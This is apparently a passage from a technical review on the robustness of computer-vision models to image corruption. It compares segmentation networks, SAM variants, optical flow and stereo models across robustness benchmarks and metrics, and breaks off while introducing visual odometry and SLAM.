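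CD and rCD can lead to opposite conclusions about robustness, as mCE and relative mCE did for ResNet-50. For example, fog reduced the scores of two older segmentation networks, PSPNet from 78.8% to 34.4% and ICNet from 65.9% to 27.3%. With ICNet as the reference, PSPNet looks more robust by CD (90%) but less robust by rCD (115%).

Kamann and Rother concluded that robustness mostly increases with clean performance, contrary to image classification. This contrast depends on rCD, because CD fell as clean performance rose for nearly all their models, much as mCE does for classifiers. Among the DeepLabv3+ backbones, rCD usually fell too, so the better models also lost fewer points to corruption. The exceptions were Xception-65 on PASCAL VOC and the ResNets on ADE20K.

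The pattern is visible in plain averages of their Cityscapes results. The averages leave out lens blur, which hardly affected most models.

| Model | Clean mIoU | Mean over 18 corruptions | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 33.4 | 38.6 | 46% |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 50% |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 41.1 | 36.0 | 53% |
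| DeepLabv3+, Xception-41 | 77.8 | 44.3 | 33.5 | 57% |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-65 | 78.4 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 57% |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | 78.6 | 45.1 | 33.5 | 57% |
| ICNet | 65.9 | 28.6 | 37.3 | 43% |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 34.9 | 43.9 | 44% |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 39.6 | 41.3 | 49% |

Faster R-CNN lost about 18 points of AP with every backbone, but DeepLabv3+ lost between 33.5 and 38.6 points of mIoU depending on the backbone. Most of that difference is between backbone families. The three Xceptions lost almost exactly the same number of points, although their clean scores are too close together to show much of a trend.

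The relationship does not hold outside DeepLabv3+. The six other networks in the study tended to lose more points the better they were on clean images, as the last three rows suggest. GSCNN had the best clean score of all and fell to 2.6% under impulse noise. Kamann and Rother compare this group with Hendrycks and Dietterich's classifiers. They used public checkpoints for most of these networks but trained every DeepLabv3+ model themselves, so differences in training could explain some of the gap. The claim that segmentation differs from classification therefore holds for one architecture, and mainly for the step from ResNet or MobileNet to Xception.

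### Taking DeepLabv3+ apart

DeepLabv3+ contains several parts that a designer can remove or exchange:

- **Atrous convolution** spreads out the points that a filter reads. An ordinary 3×3 filter reads nine neighbouring positions. At a rate of 6 it reads nine positions that are six apart, and so spans a 13×13 area with the same nine weights.
- **Atrous spatial pyramid pooling (ASPP)** runs such filters side by side at rates of 6, 12 and 18, which shows the network each location at several scales.
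- **The dense prediction cell** is an alternative to ASPP. An automated search chose its layout to maximise performance on clean images.
- **The long-range link** passes detailed features from an early stage of the backbone straight to the last stage of the network.
- **Global average pooling** adds a single summary of the whole image. The standard version in this study does not include it.

The table gives the mIoU of each version with the Xception-71 backbone on Cityscapes. The last column averages the same 18 corruptions as before.

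| Version | Clean | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | JPEG | Snow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.6 | 60.9 | 14.9 | 40.2 | 18.8 | 45.1 |
| Without ASPP | 73.9 | 59.5 | 18.5 | 39.9 | 17.6 | 43.8 |
| No atrous convolution in the backbone | 77.9 | 57.9 | 7.7 | 40.7 | 18.2 | 42.4 |
| Dense prediction cell for ASPP | 78.8 | 59.4 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 14.4 | 41.7 |
| Without the long-range link | 77.9 | 63.2 | 13.9 | 36.1 | 16.9 | 44.4 |
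| With global average pooling | 78.6 | 61.7 | 9.7 | 40.6 | 16.8 | 44.4 |

The version with the dense prediction cell scored highest on clean images and lowest on average under corruption. Choosing it for its clean mIoU would have gained 0.2 points on clean images but lost 3.4 under corruption. The cell also made networks with other backbones less robust to blur, lowering the score under defocus by 6.8 points with MobileNet-V2 and 4.1 with Xception-65. Kamann and Rother suspect that the search overfitted the cell to clean data. They also suggest that the cell captures fewer scales than ASPP because it begins with a single filter at a small rate.

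Atrous convolution in the backbone helped most against noise. At the mildest level of Gaussian noise, removing it lowered the score by 12.2 points with Xception-71, 10.8 with ResNet-101 and 8.0 with ResNet-50. It also helped against blur, though less. Kamann and Rother suggest that it helps because blur makes neighbouring pixels alike, so a filter that skips some of them may gather more information.

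The network without ASPP lost 30.1 points on average, compared with 33.5 for the standard version, making it the most robust of the six by that measure. However, it scored lower than the standard version on clean images and, on average, on corrupted ones, although it scored higher under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

The effect of the long-range link depended on the backbone. With Xception-71, removing the link improved the score under defocus blur but lowered it under JPEG compression and snow. With MobileNet-V2, removing it lowered the score by 5.1 points under defocus blur, and with ResNet-101, removing it made the network more vulnerable to noise. The link could plausibly help or hurt because early features contain the finest detail but also the most noise.

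Several of these effects did not carry over to the other datasets. On PASCAL VOC, atrous convolution did not protect against blur, which Kamann and Rother attribute to the dataset's lack of small, distant objects. Global average pooling improved results on both clean and corrupted PASCAL VOC images. On ADE20K, most changes other than removing ASPP made little difference. The harm from the dense prediction cell was more consistent. With Xception-71, CD averaged 106% on PASCAL VOC and 101% on ADE20K compared with the standard version. Kamann and Rother trained 102 networks, one for each combination, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

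These results complicate the argument that a better head cannot make up for damage in the backbone. The dense prediction cell replaces part of the head without changing the backbone's design, but the average under corruption dropped by 3.4 points, so changing the head can evidently lower performance under corruption. However, Kamann and Rother retrained the whole network each time, so the new head may also have changed what the backbone learned.

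### Seventy-six newer checkpoints

DeepLabv3+ dates from 2018, and most recent segmentation networks use other designs. The segmentation half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* covers 76 checkpoints (trained copies of models) on ADE20K, Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC. It applies the usual 15 corruptions at severity 3 and, as for detectors, ranks models mainly by their lowest mIoU.

Models with transformer backbones did clearly better under corruption than those with convolutional ones, and slightly better on clean images. Mask2Former allows a more direct comparison because it works with either kind, and it scored higher on clean images with transformers. However, the benchmark counts InternImage, the model that held up best, as a transformer, although its central operation is a deformable convolution. Deformable convolutions had also helped Faster R-CNN on COCO-C. Some of the apparent advantage of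 transformers may therefore come from larger or newer backbones.

As with detectors, model size alone explains little of the difference in performance. The number of parameters correlated moderately with clean mIoU and more weakly with the worst-case score. Even InternImage lost a large part of its clean performance in the worst case, and DeepLabV3, the predecessor of DeepLabv3+, generalised poorly.

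Models' clean scores on ADE20K and Cityscapes agreed closely, but their worst-case scores correlated only weakly. This is a reason not to choose a model for street scenes by its corruption results on ADE20K. It also fits Kamann and Rother's finding that the effects of design choices varied between datasets. However, average scores on Cityscapes did correlate with scores on ACDC, a dataset of street scenes recorded in bad weather.

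### What a fall in mIoU hides

Suppose a street image contains a pole 10 pixels wide and 300 high, and a block of road 1,000 pixels wide and 400 high. Blur causes a network to place both regions four pixels too far to the right. The predicted pole shares 6 of its 10 columns with the real one, and together they cover 14, so

$$IoU_{\text{pole}} = \frac{6}{14} \approx 0.43, \qquad IoU_{\text{road}} = \frac{996}{1004} \approx 0.99$$

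If the network instead labels all 3,000 of the pole's pixels as road, the pole's IoU is 0 and the road's is still 0.99. If the pole was perfectly segmented before and the other 17 of the 19 classes are unchanged, mIoU falls by about 5 points, as it would if every class lost 5 points.

mIoU does at least give the pole class as much weight as the road class. Within a class, however, large objects still dominate, as Cordts and colleagues noted. A nearby pedestrian might cover 60,000 pixels and a distant one 600. A network that finds the nearby pedestrian perfectly and misses ten distant ones has an IoU of 60,000/66,000, or 0.91, for the class, although it has missed ten people out of eleven.

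Image corruption can harm segmentation of some classes more than others. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (Cheng and Li, 2026) tested DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes images that were darkened, blurred or partly covered, at three severities each. The paper numbers the classes without naming them, so the names in this table assume the usual Cityscapes order. "Dark" combines darkening with added noise.

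| Class | Clean | Dark, level 2 | Dark, level 3 | Motion blur, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 98 | 93 | 82 | 84 |
| Car | 93 | 75 | 41 | 76 |
| Person | 78 | 60 | 38 | 46 |
| Traffic sign | 74 | 41 | 14 | 33 |
| Pole | 69 | 46 | 21 | 23 |
| Rider | 51 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Motorcycle | 67 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Bus | 88 | 18 | 0 | 47 |
| mIoU, all 19 classes | 77 | 48 | 26 | 43 |

At the middle level of darkness, the score for roads fell by 5 points and the score for motorcycles by 57. Motion blur cut the score for poles to a third, while roads kept most of theirs. The blur ran horizontally, which is the worst direction for a thin vertical object. In the darkest images, the network found essentially no buses, even though they are large, but still recognised some poles. This may be because buses are rare in the training images and easy to confuse with trucks or trains.

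Cheng and Li's comparison of three networks calls for some caution because five of SegFormer's nine scores on corrupted images are identical to DeepLab's, which suggests a copying error. The class results for DeepLab agree with what Kamann and Rother saw in individual images. On a blurred street scene, their network labelled riders as pedestrians and large areas of road as pavement. Without atrous convolution, it often missed small, distant objects.

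Edge accuracy needs a separate score because a model can have a respectable IoU even when its outlines are mostly inaccurate. Normalised surface distance measures how much of the predicted and true outlines lie within a set distance of each other. *RobustMedSAM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports it for the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines an object that a user points to. On artificially degraded photographs of skin lesions, SAM had an IoU of 0.64, but only about 9% of the outlines agreed to within two pixels. This result does not isolate the effect of corruption, because it covers only degraded images and skin lesions often have no sharp border to begin with.

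Unlike average precision, mIoU also does not depend on the network's confidence. A network that predicts a wrong label with 51% confidence scores the same as one that predicts it with 99% confidence, although a driving system could treat the lower confidence as a warning.

### Segmentation from a prompt

SAM takes a prompt, usually one or more clicks or a box, and returns a mask without naming the object. *Towards Any-Quality Image Segmentation via Generative and Adaptive Latent Space Enhancement* is one of several recent attempts to make it work on degraded images. When SAM is tested on such images, the prompt usually comes from the true mask. The model therefore does not have to find or classify the object, and those may be the steps that corruption disrupts in an ordinary segmentation network.

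Box prompts are especially informative. Filling in the box around a circular object would give an IoU of $\pi/4$, or about 0.79, however noisy the image, while doing the same for a diagonal pole would give an IoU close to zero. Box-prompted results can therefore look robust because the box already provides most of the mask, though how much it provides depends on the object's shape.

Prompt type had a large effect in medical tests by Li and colleagues, who applied 12 artificial corruptions and measured the Dice score. This score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the sum of their areas. On degraded images, MedSAM, a version of SAM for medical images, scored 0.80 with a box prompt and 0.20 with three points inside the object. MedSAM's developers had trained it only with boxes, and with points it scored about 0.20 on clean images too. A researcher who tested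 it only on degraded images with point prompts might wrongly attribute the low score to the corruption.

Ordinary SAM, again with three points, scored only slightly lower on degraded images (0.613) than on clean ones (0.621). However, RobustMedSAM, the hardened model that the study proposes, scored higher on degraded images (0.719) than on clean ones (0.620). Its training rewarded correct masks only on degraded images, which may explain this, but the result is odd enough to make the clean and degraded averages an uncertain basis for measuring how much corruption lowers scores.

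Even with box prompts, ordinary SAM leaves considerable room for improvement. *GaRA-SAM* (2025) reports box-prompted scores of 74.3 and 65.9 for a large version of SAM in two test settings. A variant trained on artificial corruptions reached 80.0 and 71.6, and one trained on real degraded images reached 89.7 and 88.8. Part of the last variant's lead may come from training on similar scenes and labelling rather than from robustness.

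SAM 3, the latest version, also accepts text such as "yellow bus" and outlines every matching object. A text prompt specifies what to look for but not where, so this test is closer to ordinary semantic segmentation. To label a whole image, a program runs SAM 3 with each class name and combines the masks. *ActiveSAM* (Tran and Shen, 2026) saves time by first running the model at low resolution to estimate how likely each class is to be present, then producing full masks only for classes above a threshold. The paper reports that this system kept high scores under noise, blur, JPEG compression and fog, while older methods built on CLIP, a model that matches whole images with captions, deteriorated badly.

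The presence check could create a new kind of failure. If corruption pushed the score for "bicycle" just below the threshold, SAM 3 would miss every bicycle in the image, even if it could have outlined them well.

Tests on aerial images also suggest that SAM 3 handles corruption well. In *ROSE-SAM3*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied six corruptions to eight datasets of aerial and drone images. Their system, which uses SAM 3 without further training, averaged 57.3% mIoU on clean images and 54.7% on corrupted ones. Gaussian noise lowered the score most, to 52.4%. Noise was also the most harmful of the broad groups of corruptions that Kamann and Rother tested. CorrCLIP, a CLIP-based method, averaged 40.7% on clean images and 23.8% on corrupted ones, although its clean score comes from an earlier publication and the set-ups may differ.

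SAM 3's small loss is not directly comparable with the 33 points that DeepLabv3+ lost on Cityscapes. Song and colleagues used only one strength for each corruption, which may have been mild. ActiveSAM scored higher on their corrupted images (50.0%) than on clean ones (47.9%), which is hard to explain if the two tests were otherwise identical.

Prompt wording mattered about as much as the corruption. On four of the datasets, Song and colleagues compared basic class names with a larger set of descriptions selected on clean images. The added descriptions raised average mIoU under corruption from 52.0% to 55.1%, a gain slightly larger than their system's entire drop from clean to corrupted images across the eight datasets. Shadow and motion blur still weakened edges and thin structures regardless of the prompt.

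## Optical flow and stereo on corrupted video

Detectors and segmentation networks can process each image separately, but an optical flow model compares two successive frames, and a stereo model compares the left and right images from a pair of cameras. A point's sideways shift between the two stereo images is its disparity $d$, which gives its depth $Z = fB/d$, where $f$ is the focal length and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. Near objects therefore shift more than distant ones. Both tasks depend on matching points between two images, so corruption can cause errors by making the images differ, even when each is clear enough by itself.

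### How corruption affects a match

A simple flow method compares brightness directly. Suppose a small patch moves by $v$ between frames $I_1$ and $I_2$, so that $I_2(x+v) = I_1(x)$. For each candidate motion $u$, the method computes a matching cost over the patch,

$$C(u) = \text{mean}\left[\left(I_1(x) - I_2(x+u)\right)^2\right]$$

and chooses the candidate with the lowest cost. On clean frames, the true motion costs nothing. Networks such as RAFT, the basis of many current flow models, compare learned features instead of brightness and refine their estimate over several steps, but much the same reasoning applies.

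If the same blur affects both frames, the matching error of the true motion is still zero, because the blurred patch looks the same in each. But blur removes texture, which lowers the error of wrong candidates and makes the choice less certain. Independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each frame adds $2\sigma^2$ to the expected error of every candidate. The true motion still has the lowest expected error, but random fluctuations can give a wrong candidate a lower measured error, especially on smooth surfaces such as roads.

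Frost on the lens is worse because it creates a false match. If a frost pattern $F$ with opacity $\alpha$ covers both frames, the costs of the true motion and of no motion are

$$C(v) = \alpha^2\,\text{mean}\left[(F(x)-F(x+v))^2\right], \qquad C(0) = (1-\alpha)^2\,\text{mean}\left[(I_1(x)-I_2(x))^2\right]$$

When the frost is dense or strongly textured, zero motion fits the frames better than the true motion does, so the method estimates zero motion for the street.

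Falling rain adds its own motion to a video. If optical flow is defined as the motion of visible surfaces, the correct flow at a pixel covered by a raindrop is the drop's motion, but a driving system needs the motion of the car behind the drop. Oei and colleagues note that rain is a disturbance in driving but may be part of the scene for a film editor.

### How RobustSpring corrupts a video

RobustSpring starts from Spring, a set of computer-rendered stereo videos with known motion. Oei and colleagues applied 20 corruptions to its 2,000 test images, half of them from each camera, to produce 40,000 corrupted images. The list contains the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich reserved for tuning, and rain. Three kinds of consistency make these corruptions suitable for matching:

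- **Over time:** frost keeps a coherent pattern on one camera from frame to frame, but the other camera has a different pattern.
- **Between stereo views:** a change in brightness or contrast is equally strong in both cameras.
- **In depth:** snow, rain and fog belong to the three-dimensional scene. A snowflake follows a path through space, and its position in each camera's image depends on how far away it is.

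The four types of noise have none of these properties. Each image receives a fresh random pattern, as it would from a real sensor.

The fog shows how depth enters the calculation. For a pixel with clean value $I$ at depth $D$, the corrupted value is

$$\hat I = I\,e^{-D\ln 20/d_m} + l\left(1-e^{-D\ln 20/d_m}\right)$$

where $d_m$ is the visibility range and $l$ the brightness of the sky. At the full visibility range, the object contributes 1/20 of the pixel's value and the fog the rest. At half that range, it still contributes about 22%. Spring keeps the true depths of its test scenes secret, so Oei and colleagues estimated them with MS-RAFT+, which is also one of the flow models they tested.

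Each corruption has only one severity. Testing a single scene flow model on all 20 corruptions already produces 2.1 terabytes of predictions, and five severities would produce five times as much. To make the corruptions similarly strong, Oei and colleagues adjusted each one until the structural similarity between corrupted and clean images was about 0.7, or about 0.2 for noise. The value for noise is lower because structural similarity is more sensitive to noise than to blur. To check the settings for five of the corruptions, they asked viewers which of three strengths looked like a reasonable corruption of a clean frame. Viewers chose the benchmark's strength in 87% of 140 comparisons.

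This is more systematic than the uneven severity levels of ImageNet-C, but the balance between noise and the other corruptions still depends on human judgement. How strong a corruption looks to people may also differ from how strongly it affects a network, and structural similarity only weakly predicted which corruptions harmed Faster R-CNN.

### Stability without the true motion

RobustSpring's score comes from the Lipschitz ratio, which measures how much a function's output changes relative to its input. For a model $f$, clean images $I$ and corrupted images $I^c$, the ratio is

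$$L^c = \frac{\|f(I)-f(I^c)\|}{\|I-I^c\|}$$

A high value means that a small change in the images causes a large change in the predicted motion. Oei and colleagues argue that the denominator is similar for all corruptions because they equalised structural similarity. They therefore drop it and keep the distance between the two predictions,

$$R^c_{EPE} = EPE\left[f(I),\,f(I^c)\right]$$

This is the prediction stability score, in pixels, and lower is better.

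Dropping the denominator makes no difference when comparing two models on the same corruption, since both receive the same images. But the average over 20 corruptions may weight them quite differently without it, because the denominator measures changes in pixel values, which can be large under fog even when structural similarity stays high.

Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues (2025), in *FlowBench*, instead measure how far the flow predicted from corrupted frames is from the true flow. Their benchmark covers 57 checkpoints, three datasets, 23 common corruptions and nine adversarial attacks. They found that the methods that perform best on standard benchmarks were not reliable under these conditions.

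Yi, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Dependable Optical Flow*, report stability together with the change in accuracy. If $g$ is the true flow, their accuracy score is

$$R^d = EPE\left[f(I^c),\,g\right] - EPE\left[f(I),\,g\right]$$

A positive value means that corruption increased the error, and a negative value means that it reduced it.

The scores can disagree even for a single pixel. In this example, all motion is horizontal and measured in pixels, and C comes from a model that returns 3 for every input.

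| Pixel | True flow | Clean prediction | Corrupted prediction | Stability error | Error under corruption | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Pixels A and B have the same poor stability score, although corruption corrected the prediction for A and worsened the one for B. The constant model is perfectly stable and loses no accuracy under corruption, so only its error against the true flow shows that it is useless.

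The stability error $R^s$ limits how much corruption can change a model's accuracy. By the triangle inequality, the error at a pixel cannot change by more than the prediction moves, and averaging over pixels gives $|R^d| \le R^s$. A low stability error therefore guarantees that accuracy has hardly changed, but when the stability error is high, accuracy may have become much worse, stayed the same or improved.

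Oei and colleagues accept that a model that always gave the same output would be perfectly stable. They defend the score by arguing that accuracy and robustness are different qualities that sometimes compete, so a benchmark should report them separately. RobustSpring appears alongside Spring's existing accuracy ranking, where such a model would do very badly. They also argue that using the true flow requires deciding how a corruption changes it, which is ambiguous for rain, snow and elastic transform.

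The ambiguity is real for those corruptions, but it does not arise for noise, JPEG compression or brightness. These leave the scene's motion unchanged, so the original true flow is still correct, and a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly stable. For these corruptions, a score without ground truth is useful mainly because it also works on videos whose true motion nobody has measured.

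A stability score could penalise a model for correctly tracking raindrops. Oei and colleagues tested this by recomputing the scores without the pixels altered by rain, about 90% of the image, and the scores changed by at most 5%. When they did the same for snow, which altered about 60% of the pixels, the scores fell by up to 25%. Most of the instability in current models is therefore a real failure, in which motion from the particles spreads to the background. A future model that confined its response to the drops could still receive a worse score than it deserved.

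The results from Yi and colleagues show when the choice of score matters most. They tested RAFT on corrupted frames from KITTI, a dataset of real street scenes that this version of RAFT had not trained on. Its error on clean frames was 4.3 pixels. The table gives averages over five severities, in pixels.

| Corruption | Stability error | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 1.5 | 0.2 |
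| Camera motion blur | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| JPEG | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| Spatter | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| Frost | 25.2 | 23.5 |

Under frost, the two scores are nearly equal, so almost all the instability is lost accuracy. Under pixelation, RAFT's predictions moved by 1.5 pixels on average but became only 0.2 pixels less accurate. A stability score therefore identifies a collapse well but is a doubtful way to rank models under mild corruption. The choice of score can also change the overall ranking. DPFlow, a 2025 network, ranked ninth of 14 by stability and third by accuracy loss.

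Farnebäck's algorithm, a classical method from 2003, behaved like pixel A. Under Gaussian noise, its output changed by 5.5 pixels while its error fell by 1.3 pixels. Its error on clean frames was 25.6 pixels, so it had plenty of room to improve by accident. When neural networks improved, the gains were usually small. The error of GMA, a descendant of RAFT, fell by up to 0.3 pixels on underexposed frames. Yi and colleagues suggest that corruption may hide misleading detail, but with only 80 test pairs, differences of this size could also be due to chance.

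### Nine flow models on RobustSpring

Oei and colleagues tested nine flow models from 2017 to 2024. The table shows their stability errors, averaged within each group of corruptions. "Digital" covers pixelation, JPEG and elastic transform. "Moved" is the share of pixels whose predicted motion changed by more than one pixel. The last column is the ordinary error on clean frames, measured against the true flow. All values except "Moved" are in pixels.

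| Model | Colour | Blur | Noise | Digital | Weather | Mean of 20 | Median | Moved | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 2.96 | 1.20 | 18% | 0.36 |
| GMFlow | 0.4 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 41% | 0.94 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 7.9 | 3.62 | 1.71 | 23% | 0.64 |
| FlowFormer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 3.77 | 2.14 | 22% | 0.72 |
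| GMA | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 11.0 | 4.03 | 1.39 | 21% | 0.91 |
| SPyNet | 4.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 9.6 | 4.29 | 2.82 | 38% | 4.16 |
| RAFT | 1.1 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 5.64 | 2.60 | 20% | 1.48 |
| FlowNet2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 24.3 | 7.01 | 1.47 | 19% | 1.04 |
| PWC-Net | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 22.9 | 7.25 | 2.77 | 32% | 2.29 |

Weather did the most harm to every model. Colour changes did the least harm to seven of the nine models, all except SPyNet and, narrowly, PWC-Net. Only five of the 20 corruptions are weather, but they account for 73% of SEA-RAFT's total and 87% of FlowNet2's, so the mean mostly reflects the effect of weather.

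FlowNet2 ranks second to last by the mean because its predictions moved by 64 pixels in rain and 40 in snow. Without those two corruptions, its mean would be 2.0 pixels, behind only SEA-RAFT at 1.9. It was also the most stable model under noise. FlowNet2 could work well for a robot that operates indoors in poor light, despite its low overall rank.

GMFlow, by contrast, avoided very large errors in rain and snow, so its mean is almost as low as SEA-RAFT's, but 41% of its pixels moved by more than one pixel, the highest share of the nine models. SEA-RAFT has the lowest mean and median, and GMA has the second-lowest median.

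SEA-RAFT's lead may be partly due to its training data. Oei and colleagues write that none of the models had trained on Spring, but they list SEA-RAFT's checkpoint as "Spring (M)". If that checkpoint did train on Spring, its low clean error and high stability may partly reflect familiar scenes. When Yi and colleagues trained SEA-RAFT and its competitors on a common mix of datasets without Spring, SEA-RAFT ranked only tenth of 14 for stability on KITTI.

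Accurate models tended to be more stable, but the relationship was weak and depended on the corruption. In rain and snow, the errors of accurate models stayed close to the particles, while those of weaker models spread across the background. Under noise, three of the four most stable models were the oldest networks in the test, FlowNet2, SPyNet and PWC-Net. Oei and colleagues suggest that accurate models rely on fine detail, which noise disturbs. The noise results broadly agreed with errors on noisy real frames from KITTI.

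The effect of architecture is harder to establish. Oei and colleagues suspect that GMFlow and FlowFormer do badly under noise because they search for matches across the whole image. But Yi and colleagues found that GMFlowNet, a different network that also matches globally, was more stable under noise than SKFlow, which searches a smaller area. Neither study changed the search range while keeping the rest of a network fixed.

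### Stereo and scene flow

Stereo models were even more sensitive to noise. Under Gaussian noise, LEAStereo's disparities changed by 81 pixels on average, compared with 1.3 under a change in brightness. No stereo model was the most stable under both noise and rain. RAFT-Stereo's disparities changed by only 20 pixels under the same noise but by 79 in rain, where ACVNet's changed by 13.

LEAStereo's results varied less between corruptions when it was trained on KITTI than on synthetic scenes, possibly because KITTI's real photographs contain some sensor noise. The standard deviation was 5 pixels for the KITTI version and 31 for the synthetic version, which is the one used in these results. Their median shifts were similar, at 7.6 and 6.8 pixels. The KITTI version was less accurate on clean Spring images, with an error of 6.2 pixels compared with 3.9.

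Scene flow combines optical flow and stereo to estimate how each point moves in three dimensions. Oei and colleagues tested two scene flow models, M-FUSE and RAFT-3D. Corruption changed their optical flow by an average of 3.4 and 5.0 pixels, respectively, so they were no more robust than ordinary flow models. Their disparities for the second frame were stable but wrong. RAFT-3D's changed by only 0.14 pixels under corruption but were already 8.1 pixels off on clean images.

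### Faults between frames and in the video stream

RobustSpring does not cover everything that can go wrong between a camera and a flow model. An automatic exposure control may brighten one frame and not the next, and a video encoder may discard detail or lose data. Yi and colleagues built two benchmarks from real footage to test such faults. They used 24 corruptions at five severities, seven of which change the relationship between frames:

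- overexposure or underexposure of one frame in a pair
- snow with different flakes in each frame
- blur from moving objects, made by averaging neighbouring frames of high-speed video
- H.264 video compression at a set quality or a set bitrate
- bit errors in the encoded video

KITTI-FC applies 20 of the corruptions to 80 pairs of street images with known motion. GoPro-FC applies all 24 to five hand-held videos, sampled at 10 and 30 frames per second. It has no ground-truth flow, so it can measure only stability. Yi and colleagues tested 33 variants of 17 methods.

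A control experiment with RAFT shows that a mismatch between frames can itself increase the error. At the strongest setting, overexposing both frames increased the error by 1.8 pixels, while overexposing only one increased it by 5.7. At the mildest setting, there was no difference.

Snow gave the opposite result. At the strongest setting, different snow in each frame increased the error by 10.6 pixels, and an identical layer fixed to both frames increased it by 24.5. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the fixed layer hiding the same parts of the image in both frames. The fixed layer also creates a false match at zero motion, as frost does, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Either way, consistency between frames helps when the corruption moves with the scene or affects it evenly, and harms when the corruption stays still while the scene moves.

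Faults in the video stream were moderately harmful. The table gives RAFT's stability error on GoPro-FC, in pixels.

| Corruption | 30 frames per second | 10 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Bit errors | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Object motion blur | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| JPEG | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| H.264, set bitrate | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| H.264, set quality | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Spatter | 7.6 | 21.1 |
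| Frost | 11.0 | 32.0 |

The errors are larger at 10 frames per second because objects move further between frames. As a share of the predicted motion, however, JPEG compression did less harm at the lower rate (about 10%) than at the higher one (14%). The bit-error result depends on an artificial way of damaging the file, which Yi and colleagues describe as a proxy for real transmission failures.

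As with detectors, the amount of pixel change did not reliably predict how much a corruption increased error. On KITTI-FC, fog changed pixel values far more than JPEG compression did, but fog increased RAFT's error by 2.1 pixels and JPEG increased it by 6.0. On 33 image pairs where JPEG and a change in colour saturation altered the image by about the same amount, Yi and colleagues found a stability error of 8.0 pixels for JPEG and 1.4 for saturation. Compression removes the fine local patterns that a matcher needs and that a colour change mostly preserves.

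Corrupted images with equal structural similarity can also differ in difficulty between datasets. Yi and colleagues ran the RAFT checkpoint from RobustSpring on corrupted KITTI images with similar structural similarity scores. JPEG compression shifted its predictions by about 10 pixels on KITTI, compared with 3.2 on RobustSpring, and spatter shifted them by 17, compared with 8.0. Frosted-glass blur shifted them by about one pixel on both. The datasets differ in motion, texture and the details of each corruption, so the gap does not prove that real scenes are harder than rendered ones.

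Further training on clean KITTI images also had mixed effects. It reduced SEA-RAFT's clean error from 3.8 to 1.7 pixels and its stability error under Gaussian noise from 8.5 to 3.2. Under snow, however, the stability error rose from 14.0 to 43.6 pixels, and the error added by snow rose from 12.1 to 42.5. RAFT and GMA also became much worse in snow, while DPFlow improved slightly. Testing the tuned SEA-RAFT only on clear-weather footage would not reveal its larger errors in snow.

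## Visual odometry and SLAM on corrupted video

Visual odometry joins motion estimates from many pairs of frames into one path. Each new position starts from the last, so an error in one estimate can carry into later positions, whereas an optical flow model treats each pair separately. Corruption can leave a visual odometry system with too few matches between frames, so that it loses track of the camera, or with slightly wrong matches that make it drift from the true path.

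### From frames to a path

Mur-Artal and Tardós (2016), in *ORB-SLAM2*, describe a widely used system with three main processes that run in parallel:

- **Tracking** finds distinctive points in each new frame and describes the pattern around each one with a short code, an ORB feature. It matches these codes to points in a 3D map and works out the camera pose that fits the matches best.
- **Local mapping** keeps some frames as keyframes, adds new points to the map, and adjusts recent keyframes and points together.
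- **Loop closing** recognises places that the camera has visited before and corrects the drift that has built up since.

To find the pose, tracking looks for the rotation $R$ and position $t$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \rho\left(\left\|x_i - \pi(RX_i+t)\right\|^2\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the place where point $i$ appears in the image, $X_i$ is its position in the map, $\pi$ projects a 3D point onto the image, and $\rho$ limits the influence of large errors. Bundle adjustment minimises the same kind of error but can also move the map points and several camera poses at once.

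Corruption affects feature extraction, the first step in feature-based SLAM. Blur removes corners, while noise creates false ones and changes the descriptors of real ones. ORB-SLAM2 uses the same features to track, build its map and recognise places. Thomas and colleagues point out that a corruption that breaks tracking therefore also makes it harder for the system to recover.

Teed, Lipson and Deng (2022), in *Deep Patch Visual Odometry*, replaced the corners with small image patches at random positions. Their system, DPVO, repeats a cycle of three steps:

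1. It projects each patch into nearby frames, using its current estimates of depth and camera pose.
2. A network compares features around the projected position, then proposes a correction in pixels and a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Bundle adjustment changes the poses and depths to agree with the corrected positions, giving more weight to confident ones.

DPVO discards old frames, so it cannot correct its drift when the camera returns to a familiar place. *Deep Patch Visual SLAM* (2024) adds loop closure to correct this drift. The earlier DROID-SLAM (Teed and Deng, 2021) follows a similar cycle but matches a dense grid of positions across the whole image. A second process repeatedly adjusts all keyframes and links distant ones when the camera revisits a place.

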